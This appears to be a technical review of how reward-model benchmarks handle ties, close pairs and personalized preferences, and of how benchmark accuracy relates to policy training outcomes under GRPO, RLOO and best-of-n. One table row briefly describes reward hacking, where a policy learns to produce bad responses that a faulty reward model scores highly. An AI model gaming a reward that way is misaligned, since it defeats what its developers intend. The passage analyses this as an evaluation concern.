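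Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, put the preference in the prompt instead. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses that varied in features such as formality, detail and technical level. Models then rewrote the prompt four times so that each version suited a different response. One task is to define armed robbery. A short, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

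Each response is correct for one version of the prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always ranks the four responses the same way gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four 25% of the time, the same as random guessing. The best models reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on best of four. They evidently adjust to the request, but still choose the wrong response from four about half the time.

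RMGAP's labels come from the design of its prompts, not from votes, and people inspected only a random 20% of the tasks. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can follow a user's stated preference. Users often don't state one, and neither personalized benchmark tests whether a reward model detects that people who might send the same prompt would disagree about the answer.

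## Ties and how to score them

Most benchmark builders discard pairs that raters agree are tied. Those who keep them must decide what a tie means and what counts as a reward model predicting one, and either decision can change which model ranks first.

### What a tie can mean

A rater who calls a pair a tie may mean that the two responses are equally good, or that any difference is too small to notice. In both cases the quality gap is close to zero. But some raters choose a tie because they can't decide, perhaps because one response is more accurate and the other is clearer. Those responses may differ a great deal, and another rater might strongly prefer one.

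Rating forms often use one option for both small differences and indecision, such as "Unsure or A is negligibly better" in Multimodal RewardBench 2. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, defines ties more narrowly. It uses a model to label pairs of robot videos and instructs it to call a tie only if "both videos genuinely show the same level" of task completion. This produces more wins and losses to learn from, but some will be guesses.

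"Both bad" is a different verdict from "both good". The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish two excellent answers from two useless ones, because the quality gap is zero in both cases. A developer would still want to know the difference, since neither useless answer is worth showing to a user. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* therefore gave its model judges four options: A, B, "Both" and "Neither".

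The number of ties also depends on the judge. The same paper had two language models check Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for pairs of equally good responses. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 found 847 ties and Qwen2 found 3,553.

Even so, ties seem to be a fairly good sign of a close comparison. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Pairs of chatbots that split the non-tied votes more evenly tended to have higher tie rates (the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575). Among the most evenly matched pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1%.

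### A preference model with room for ties

In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter θ, which is at least 1 and controls how readily raters declare a tie:

P(A better) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−Δ))

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + θe^(Δ))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better)

The formula describes a rater who perceives the true gap Δ plus random noise and declares a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds ln θ. With θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The table uses θ = 5, so the perceived gap must exceed 1.6. The last two columns give the gap that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would learn from the same raters, first if they had to pick a winner and then if the developer dropped their tied votes.

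| True gap Δ | A better | Tie | B better | Gap learned from forced choices | Gap learned without tied votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% | 1.30 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 2.15 | 4.40 |

The shrinkage under forced choice is the main theoretical result of *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. It assumes that raters who would have declared a tie pick a side at random, so A's share of the votes is P(A better) plus half of P(tie). A Bradley–Terry model that fits these votes perfectly learns

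learned gap = Δ + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

The second term always shrinks the gap, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), or 0.96 when θ = 5. Small gaps shrink by a larger percentage, with a gap of 1 shrinking by 42% and a gap of 3 by 28%. The order of the gaps stays the same, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same responses, but policy gradient training would receive a distorted signal. Dropping the tied votes distorts the signal in the other direction, because the remaining votes make raters look more decisive than they were.

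The result for forced choices depends heavily on the paper's assumption that raters choose at random when they would otherwise call a tie. The paper doesn't test whether people do this. If raters instead go with whatever slight difference they perceive, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, and the model learns the true gap.

Its experiments give only modest support. When the researchers corrected for the shrinkage while training a very small language model on HH-RLHF, test accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. But the shrinkage doesn't change the order of the gaps, so removing it shouldn't by itself improve accuracy. The gain probably came from some other effect on training. With a larger model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen. None of the experiments used ties that people had declared.

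*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used ties reported by human raters. Professional raters compared about 182,000 pairs of generated videos and could call them tied on visual quality, motion, or fit to the prompt. The researchers trained one reward model with the ordinary formula and another with the tie formula, again with θ = 5. The ordinary model gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the tie model kept most ties near zero and still gave large gaps to pairs with a clear winner. Because the ordinary formula cannot represent ties, the improvement may come from training on tied pairs rather than from this way of modelling them. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a more recent paper on video generation, also trains its reward model with the tie formula and θ = 5.

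### Reward gaps on agreed ties in text

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in reward models for text. They compared MultiPref pairs that most raters called ties with pairs where raters agreed that one response was better. For three of the models, the table gives the average predicted chance that a rater prefers the response the model scored higher. This can't fall below 50%. For NVIDIA's Nemotron, it gives the average score gap between the two responses.

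| Reward model | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 84% | 76% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on combined votes | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every vote | 67% | 58% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 7.33 | 3.48 |

All four models predict weaker preferences on ties than on other pairs, so their scores carry some information about whether a pair is a tie. But on pairs where most raters had no preference, Skywork still predicts that about 76% of raters will prefer the response it scores higher. Some gap between the two scores is unavoidable, because any random variation will put one response ahead. A rater who did prefer one response may also have had a good reason, since only a majority had to call the pair a tie. These explanations might account for a prediction of 58%, but they are unlikely to account for 76%.

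### Four scoring rules for the same verdicts

Suppose a benchmark has 20 pairs. Raters preferred one response in 12 of them and called the other 8 ties. Two reward models score the pairs. One uses a coarse scale and often gives both responses in a pair the same score, while the other uses a fine-grained scale and never does.

| Raters' verdict | Coarse model | Fine model |
|---|---|---|
| One response is better (12 pairs) | 7 right, 1 wrong, 4 ties | 9 right, 3 wrong |
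| Tie (8 pairs) | 6 ties, 2 preferences | 8 preferences |

The next table scores both models by four rules.

| Rule | Coarse model | Fine model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out every pair that the raters or the model tied | 7 of 8 (88%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Leave out raters' ties, give half credit for the model's | 9 of 12 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Leave out raters' ties, count the model's as errors | 7 of 12 (58%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
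| Score three outcomes, so that missing a tie is an error | 13 of 20 (65%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The coarse model wins, draws, loses and wins again. Leaving out its ties rewards it for giving no answer on pairs it might have got wrong. Counting ties as errors penalizes it for declaring them, because it could raise its score by flipping a coin instead. Half credit is what those coin flips would earn on average, so under that rule the model neither gains nor loses by declaring ties.

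Only the three-outcome rule uses all 20 pairs, but the fine model can't score above 60% on it because it never predicts a tie. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports a similar drop when ties are included on VideoGen-RewardBench, the benchmark that accompanies the video ratings described above. ImageReward, a reward model for images, scored 58.6% on overall preference without tied pairs and 47.1% with them. DeQA-Score, another image model, fell from 67.9% to 53.9%. Both scores dropped by about a fifth, which is what would happen if a fifth of the pairs were ties and neither model got credit for them.

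The rule for scoring ties matters less if the systems being compared have similar numbers of ties. For example, Preference Proxy Evaluations excludes tied votes, which removes the same pairs for every reward model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* tried dropping ties, splitting them, and counting them against one side, and separating closely matched chatbots took thousands of votes under all three rules.

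### Tie calibration

A reward is a real number, usually with many decimal places, so two different responses almost never get exactly the same one. The fine model may still give close pairs small gaps. Suppose its gap is below 0.5 on 6 of the 8 tied pairs, 2 of the 9 it ranked correctly and 2 of the 3 it ranked wrongly. If every gap below 0.5 counts as a tie, the fine model has the same record as the coarse one. Much of the difference between their scores came from how finely they reported rewards.

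Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a way to choose this threshold for machine translation metrics. Their method, tie calibration, takes the score differences between translations as candidate thresholds. For each candidate, it counts smaller differences as ties and calculates three-outcome accuracy against the human verdicts. It keeps the threshold with the highest accuracy. Each metric gets its own threshold, so metrics that score from 0 to 1 can be compared with metrics that score from 0 to 100. Unlike a margin filter, tie calibration keeps every pair and applies its threshold to the metric's score gap instead of the raters'.

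The researchers tested the method on data from WMT's 2022 competition, in which expert translators marked the errors in each translation. Ties were common, with 53% of English-to-German pairs tied, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Metric-X and COMET-22, two trained metrics with continuous scores, tied on about 1% of pairs. MaTESe, which predicts individual errors, tied on 72%, and a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score tied on 70%.

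An older WMT formula counted a metric's ties as errors and ranked MaTESe 16th and the GPT-4 metric 15th out of 18. Calibrated accuracy ranked them 4th and 6th. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score under the old formula from −0.459 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information.

A newer formula favoured metrics with many ties. It was undefined when a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, so WMT left that sentence out of the metric's average. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. MaTESe appeared slightly better, at 0.281 to 0.270, but Metric-X scored 0.296 on the same 773 sentences.

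Calibrated accuracy also has a weakness when ties are common. A dummy metric that labeled every English-to-German pair a tie scored 53.4%, while the best real metric scored 60.5%. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also reporting how well a metric identifies ties and how well it ranks the other pairs. Another check is to include metrics that lack the information needed to judge a translation, because a scoring method that ranks them highly is suspect. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a metric that used only the translation, without the source text, ranked anywhere from 6th to 16th depending on the scoring method.

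A threshold also depends on the data. For the metric BLEURT-20, thresholds from the 2021 and 2022 data were nearly interchangeable for English to German but not for Chinese to English, probably because the share of ties in the Chinese to English data rose from 23% to 41%. The researchers therefore chose each threshold on the test data itself. A single threshold can't overfit much on the 120,000 English to German pairs, but it could on a benchmark with a few hundred. Thresholds can also produce inconsistent ties. If scores that differ by no more than 1 count as tied, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't tie with each other.

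A reward model trained with the Rao–Kupper formula has a built-in threshold for predicting ties. When θ = 5, a tie is the most likely verdict if the two responses' scores differ by less than about 1.5.

### When the reward model declares the tie

In *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026), ties come only from the models. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, each with a generated video and a degraded version of it. In one test, the researchers cut the video into six segments and shuffled them. The original is always the right answer. Raters agreed on 347 of 360 sampled pairs, and they called all 64 control pairs of identical videos ties.

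Li and colleagues scored nine video reward models twice, first counting ties as errors and then leaving them out. The table gives each model's average accuracy, with its rank in brackets.

| Reward model | Share of ties | Ties count as errors | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1) | 73.6% (1) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2) | 69.7% (5) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% (3) | 69.8% (4) |
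| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% (4) | 69.5% (6) |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5) | 70.3% (3) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% (6) | 67.5% (7) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7) | 71.3% (2) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% (8) | 64.8% (8) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9) | 50.7% (9) |

Only VideoReward, VideoScore2 and LiFT keep their rank. VisionReward moves from seventh to second. With half credit for ties, it would score about 68.5% and rank sixth, just over a percentage point behind second place.

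Li and colleagues prefer to count ties as errors because people can see the differences between the videos. That is a good reason not to ignore ties, but counting them as errors treats a model with no preference as harshly as one that prefers the worse video. In best-of-n sampling, an arbitrary choice between two tied videos would be right half the time, so half credit suits that use better. The rule also affects one of the paper's main findings, that most of these models can't tell when a video's segments are out of order. Six of the nine score below 50% on shuffled videos if ties count as errors, but only four do if ties are left out.

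Many of the ties occur because some models use few distinct scores. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 distinct scores for about 15,000 videos, while LiFT produced ten and gave 40% of the videos the same score. The researchers also asked Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, to rate each video from 0 to 9. When they used the digit it wrote as the score, about half of a sample of pairs tied. When they instead averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, ties fell below 1%. When they asked the model for two decimal places, it used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs.

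### Questions with several correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, avoids the need for a threshold. Its Ties subset has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The researchers wrote the questions with help from AI models, so ties are based on correctness rather than votes.

The score combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and the second checks whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.7, "blue" 3.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.5. The lowest correct answer is 1.7 above the wrong one and the correct answers span only 0.8, so the model passes both tests. If it gave "red" 6.0 instead, the spread would be 2.8 and the model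 would fail the second test.

The margin and the spread are both in the model's own units, so the test works on any scale. The test is used because, in training, a policy should gain more reward from becoming correct than from switching between correct answers, which would make its responses less varied. The test is lenient, since a model with a large spread can pass if its margin is larger.

The best reward models overall aren't always the best on ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the paper's table of 21 leading models, at 84.1%, but ranks tenth on Ties, at 81.2%. LMUnit has the highest Ties score, at 90.6%. The subset has only 102 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. It still counts for a sixth of the overall score, despite containing about 5% of the prompts.

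Short factual questions are also an easy case, because people can agree on which answers are correct. There is no such standard for two long essays of similar quality, and a reward model that gives "red" and "green" similar scores may still score one essay much higher than the other.

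## Whether policy optimization turns on close pairs

A benchmark could leave out close pairs without harm if mistakes on them made no difference in training. The argument for keeping them is that training compares responses from a single policy, which are close in quality, that reward models make more mistakes on such comparisons, and that those mistakes change what the policy learns. The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good, but the third is true only of some mistakes.

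### How close one policy's responses are

Benchmarks often pair responses from two models of different ability, whereas during policy optimization the reward model scores several responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt. If the quality of those responses follows a normal distribution, two random ones differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. If one of them came from an equally variable policy whose average was two standard deviations higher, the expected gap would be 2.10 standard deviations.

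Best-of-n sampling involves even closer comparisons, because it has to tell the best few responses apart. The table gives expected qualities in standard deviations above the policy's average.

| Responses drawn | Best | Second best | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 0.36 |

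Whether a rater would notice a gap of 0.48 standard deviations depends on how much the quality of the policy's responses varies. If one standard deviation equals one unit of log-odds, a rater picks the better response about 62% of the time, which makes the pair a near-tie. If it equals three units, the rate is 81%. Some tasks don't fit the normal curve. Two answers to a maths problem may both be right, or only one may be, so a single policy can produce very wide gaps. Policy gradient training also uses every response in the sample, so a typical comparison is closer to a random pair than to the best two.

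### Accuracy on responses from one model

Multimodal RewardBench 2 allows a direct test because 57% of its pairs contain two responses from the same model. Hu and colleagues split the results of the five best judges on each task by type of pair. The table shows the average across those five judges.

| Task | Same-model pairs | Different-model pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 65.3% | 74.2% | −9.0 points |
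| Image editing | 67.9% | 74.8% | −6.9 |
| Text mixed with images | 68.9% | 79.7% | −10.8 |
| Reasoning about images | 67.0% | 66.0% | +1.0 |

On the first three tasks, all 15 results are lower for same-model pairs, by 4.5 to 12.7 points. GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 82.1% to 69.4% on responses that mix text with images. Wrong labels can't easily explain this drop. If GPT-5's true accuracy were the same on both kinds of pair, about 20% of the same-model labels would have to be wrong, even if all the other labels were right. Raters agreed on 95.2% of the pairs in that task. The filters inflated this figure, but probably not by enough to allow for that many errors.

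Results on the reasoning task suggest that small quality gaps are the cause, rather than shared authorship. One response in every pair in that task is seriously flawed, whichever models wrote them. Same-model pairs are therefore not especially close in quality, and the judges did about as well on them as on other pairs.

These judges were general-purpose models that chose between two responses, so a reward model that scores each response separately may behave differently. Judges may do even worse on the pairs that the filters removed, but the labels on those pairs are also the least reliable.

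### What a mistake on a near-tie costs

The obvious objection is that choosing the slightly worse of two similar responses loses only a little quality. In best-of-n sampling, if a reward model never misranks a pair whose quality gap is more than δ, the response it picks is at most δ worse than the best one, however many responses the developer draws. This is because picking the wrong response means misranking it against the best one, so the gap between them can't be more than δ.

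The average loss can be much smaller than the limit. With 16 responses, the best two are within half a standard deviation of each other on about 63% of prompts. A reward model that chose randomly between them on those prompts, and was otherwise perfect, would lose about 0.07 standard deviations on average, or 4% of the 1.77 that best-of-16 can gain.

Real reward models don't confine their mistakes to near-ties, however. Suppose that a reward model's score equals true quality plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed. If the model ranks a share A of the policy's own pairs correctly, then

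average gain from best-of-16 = 1.77 × sin(π(A − ½))

An accuracy of 82.1% gives a best-of-n gain of 1.49 standard deviations, and 69.4% gives 1.01. A developer who measured accuracy on pairs from different models could therefore expect about 50% more improvement than best-of-n would deliver. Most of this shortfall comes from mistakes on pairs with wider quality gaps. At 69.4% accuracy, pairs less than half a standard deviation apart account for about 40% of the mistakes on random pairs but only about 12% of the lost quality. Low accuracy on a policy's own responses is a useful warning even if the near-ties among them matter little.

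### How small errors can add up

One mistake on a close pair does limited harm, but thousands of mistakes in the same direction can add up to a large loss of quality. If a reward model slightly favours length, the policy's responses might grow by 50 words and lose 0.1 standard deviations of quality in each round of training. Every comparison within a round would be a near-tie, but after ten rounds the policy would be a full standard deviation worse. The reward model would never compare the latest responses with the original ones. Random mistakes do less harm because they push the policy in different directions on different prompts and partly cancel.

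The KL penalty limits this kind of drift, though it measures distance from the reference policy, not loss of quality. The example is hypothetical, but earlier studies found a bias toward length in both reward models and raters.

A benchmark of pairs with wide quality gaps could in principle detect the same bias. A reward model gives each response a single score, so if every version outscores the slightly shorter one before it, the longest must also outscore the original. A pair made of those two would pass a strict margin filter and expose the error. Such pairs are hard to find in advance, because there may be no model that writes the longest version until training has produced one.

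Some training algorithms also make small score differences count for more. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, draws a group of responses to each prompt and calculates

advantage = (response's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. Four responses with rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give the same advantages, although the differences between these rewards are 30 times as large.

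The objection about near-ties is therefore weaker under GRPO, because a small difference in score no longer means a small update. If the four responses are about equally good, favouring the wrong one still does little direct harm. But a group with no useful training signal now has as much influence as one with a clear winner. If the differences of 0.01 come from length, GRPO rewards length in the first group as strongly as it rewards quality in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts avoids this, because groups with small differences still produce small updates.

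### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The effect of a reward model's mistake depends on more than the quality gap between the two responses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compare training on a ground truth reward with training on an imperfect one. They call any difference between the two rewards an error, whether or not it changes a ranking, and sort errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

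Their theory covers a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of responses to one prompt. Each response has a logit, a number that sets its probability relative to the others. In the simplest version, where the responses have no features in common, policy gradient training changes each logit at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A response that is already probable therefore gains probability quickly, even if its reward is only fairly good. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with five responses. The best has a true reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the other 45%. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre response's logit starts rising at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the best response's at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy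 concentrates on the mediocre response and stays there for a long time.

Now suppose that a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The average reward falls to −0.90. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre one's falls at a rate of 0.05, so the policy moves directly to the best response. Training is therefore faster with this error than with the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

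Their full classification has five cases.

| Type | Error | Why it has this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | A response gets the wrong reward, but one below the policy's initial average | It generally loses probability anyway |
| Benign | A very improbable response gets the wrong reward | It has little influence on the updates |
| Beneficial | A mediocre response gets a low reward, and is more probable than the best one | The policy doesn't stall on it |
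| Harmful | A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | The policy can learn to produce it, which is called reward hacking |
| Harmful | A bad response gets a middling reward, and is more probable than the best one | The policy can stall on it |

An accuracy test can miss the last case. The reward model still ranks the bad response below the best one, so that pair counts as correct.

The theory has important conditions. For improbable responses, the proof sets an upper limit on the starting probability, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error may be harmless in a short run but not in a long one. The benefit of marking down a mediocre response also depends on how similar it is to the best one. Changing one response's probability tends to move the probabilities of similar responses in the same direction, so if the two are similar enough, marking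 down the mediocre one can stop the policy from ever settling on the best. Two good answers to the same question may well be similar in this way, so this exception could apply to many close pairs.

An experiment with a real language model supports the idea of stalling. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added requirements. One version gave half the reward for each requirement met, and the other gave a reward only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the policy trained with half rewards could end up learning only that one. In the same setting, the policy trained with the stricter reward learned both requirements in about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the two requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

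### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to change how they score reward models. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

score of rejected response < the larger of (score of chosen response, policy's average score on the prompt)

They estimated the policy's average score from ten sampled responses. Suppose that average is 2.0. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 1.6, the ranking is wrong but the pair still counts as correct, because training will tend to make both responses less likely. If the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 2.5, the pair counts as a mistake. The gap is 0.4 in both cases, but the scores are below the policy's average in the first and above it in the second. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

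To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, three times per combination. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others sampled for the same prompt. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth, both to label the test pairs and to measure how much each policy had improved.

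The table shows how well each kind of accuracy predicted the improvement. The rank correlations were calculated from the published results for each reward model; 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The last column covers one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-reward.

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Change in true reward with InternLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
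| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.22 (worst of 13) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −1.95 (worst) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.28 (best) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.97 (worst) |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models and made almost no difference for the others. For Qwen, the two measures hardly differed, probably because an untuned base model writes such poor responses that few test responses score below its average. Shang and colleagues report that every correlation was under 0.4. With only 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so even the improvement for the Llama models is uncertain. Giving more weight to pairs whose responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

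The measures can also lead a developer to choose different reward models. Ordinary accuracy ranks the same one first for all four policies. For Llama-3.2-3B, that model yields 26% less improvement than the best available, while harm-aware accuracy ranks the best reward model first. For OLMo, the choice based on harm-aware accuracy is worse, yielding 22% less improvement than the best available, compared with 16% less for ordinary accuracy.

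InternLM2's ordinary accuracy was 82.8% for every policy because the test pairs were the same. It was the best reward model for training OLMo, but it made two other policies much worse. No single accuracy figure, with or without close pairs, could have predicted both results.

The study also gives reason not to expect too much from better labels. ArmoRM's labels were correct by definition, since its scores were the ground truth. Shang and colleagues dropped only exact ties, about 2% of the pairs, so near-ties remained in the test. Accuracy still predicted training results poorly. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlation was negative for three of the four policies and only about 0.2 for Qwen, even though ArmoRM had relabelled those pairs too. Using prompts like those in training evidently mattered a lot.

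ArmoRM is an imperfect model of human preferences, so a reward model that shares its biases would seem better for training policies than it is. The general pattern still held when another reward model served as the ground truth and when a GPT model judged the trained policies. But all four policies had three billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may respond differently.

### Small error rates in best-of-n sampling

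Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study how a reward model's pairwise error affects best-of-n. This error is the share of pairs of the policy's own responses that the reward model misranks, and a pair counts as half an error if either the reward model or the true reward, but not both, ties the two responses. The paper proves that a small pairwise error can keep the win rate, which is how often the selected response beats a random one from the same policy, high if the developer chooses n well. But a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average quality.

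Suppose, for example, that 1% of a policy's responses contain a dangerous mistake, and the reward model gives these its highest scores but ranks all other responses correctly. It misranks only about 2% of pairs. But best-of-16 selects a dangerous response on 15% of prompts, and best-of-100 on 63%, because a dangerous response wins whenever one is sampled. How much this lowers quality depends on how bad those responses are, which pairwise error does not measure.

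Low accuracy can also do little harm, as in one of Sriraman and Block's constructions, where some responses are excellent and the rest are poor and nearly equal. The reward model's random errors are larger than the differences among the poor responses but far too small to put a poor response above an excellent one. If 10% of responses are excellent, the reward model misranks about 20% of pairs, yet best-of-n loses almost nothing, so a reward model with 80% accuracy can be much safer than one with 98%.

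Both examples support the objection that near-ties matter little, because the dangerous errors are on pairs with wide gaps, which a margin filter would keep, and the harmless ones are on close pairs. Near-ties do matter if the goal is win rate. The best of 16 responses beats a new one from the same policy 94% of the time on average, and the second best does so 88% of the time, however little the two differ in quality. These figures assume a judge who always recognizes the better response. Real raters would split their votes on near-ties, so the measured difference would be smaller.

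Sriraman and Block's bound on the lost win rate includes a term proportional to

n × pairwise error × log(1 / pairwise error)

The risk grows as the developer draws more responses. The bound is too loose to be informative for current reward models. With 16 responses and a pairwise error of 20%, the term is about 5, but a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The paper proves its results and includes no experiments.

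It also proposes a remedy that ignores the order of the highest scores. The developer draws many responses and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the ten highest-scoring of 160. In the example with dangerous responses, ordinary best-of-160 would select a dangerous response on 80% of prompts, while the random choice would do so on about 16%. With a perfect reward model, the random choice would still win about 97% of the time, compared with 99% for always taking the top response. Here, ranking the best responses precisely matters much less than avoiding a gross error.

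### Telling excellent responses from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues instead that post-training, the stage in which developers align a language model to a reward, depends on telling very good responses apart. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that errors in the high-reward region matter most.

The usual training objective shows why this is plausible. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the ideal trained policy gets 84% of its responses from the original policy's top 16%, and only 2% from the bottom half. Misranking two poor responses therefore barely affects the trained policy. Shang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about responses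 below the policy's average, though in their theory a very good response may also be too rare for an error on it to matter.

*Chasing the Tail* proposes scoring responses with rubrics as a remedy. Developers collect strong example responses from sources other than the policy being trained, and a language model uses them to write grading criteria for each prompt. The criteria are meant to ignore irrelevant features of a response. The paper reports that the method is highly effective for post-training. That result alone doesn't show that finer distinctions among the best responses caused the improvement, because a rubric that ignores irrelevant features should also reduce errors in scoring weaker responses.

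Most pairs that are close in quality contain no excellent response, and an excellent response is not always close to a good one. If quality is normally distributed, 62% of pairs within the top 16% of a policy's responses are less than half a standard deviation apart, but only about 6% of all pairs with a gap that small have both responses in the top 16%. A strict margin filter therefore removes most of the comparisons that *Chasing the Tail* treats as decisive, but restoring every close pair would mainly add comparisons between ordinary responses.

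## Whether filtered benchmarks predict the trained policy

A developer choosing a reward model wants to know which candidate will train the best policy. Training a policy with every candidate costs too much, so developers try to predict this from benchmark scores. If filtering improves a benchmark, scores on filtered pairs should predict policy quality better than scores on unfiltered ones. Shang and colleagues found correlations between reward model accuracy and policy improvement that were all below 0.4, even with labels that were correct by definition. Four other studies make similar comparisons, one with raw human votes and three with filtered or specially constructed pairs.

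### Raw votes from Chatbot Arena

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Its human-preference part contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people judged responses from 20 chatbots. Each comparison has one vote, from the user who wrote the prompt. The researchers removed duplicates, personal data and harmful content, but did not filter by rater agreement or quality gap. They excluded ties when calculating accuracy.

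Frick and colleagues tested the benchmark by using DPO to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, each on preference pairs built from a different reward model's scores. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them. Each reward model's top-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes between the trained policies and some unmodified Llama models.

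| Reward model | Accuracy, all votes | Accuracy, similar responses | Trained policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 64.3% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60.8% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 58.6% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 60.0% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 62.8% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 55.9% | 1173 |
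| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 59.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 57.7% | 1172 |

The untrained model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the outcome, and found that accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.71 for accuracy on all votes. With only nine reward models, the true value could be from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category, so the best results would probably be weaker if the experiment were repeated.

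Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene models, which four of the same researchers helped build. Without these models, the correlation falls to 0.28. Among the other seven, OffsetBias has one of the lowest accuracies but produced the second-best policy.

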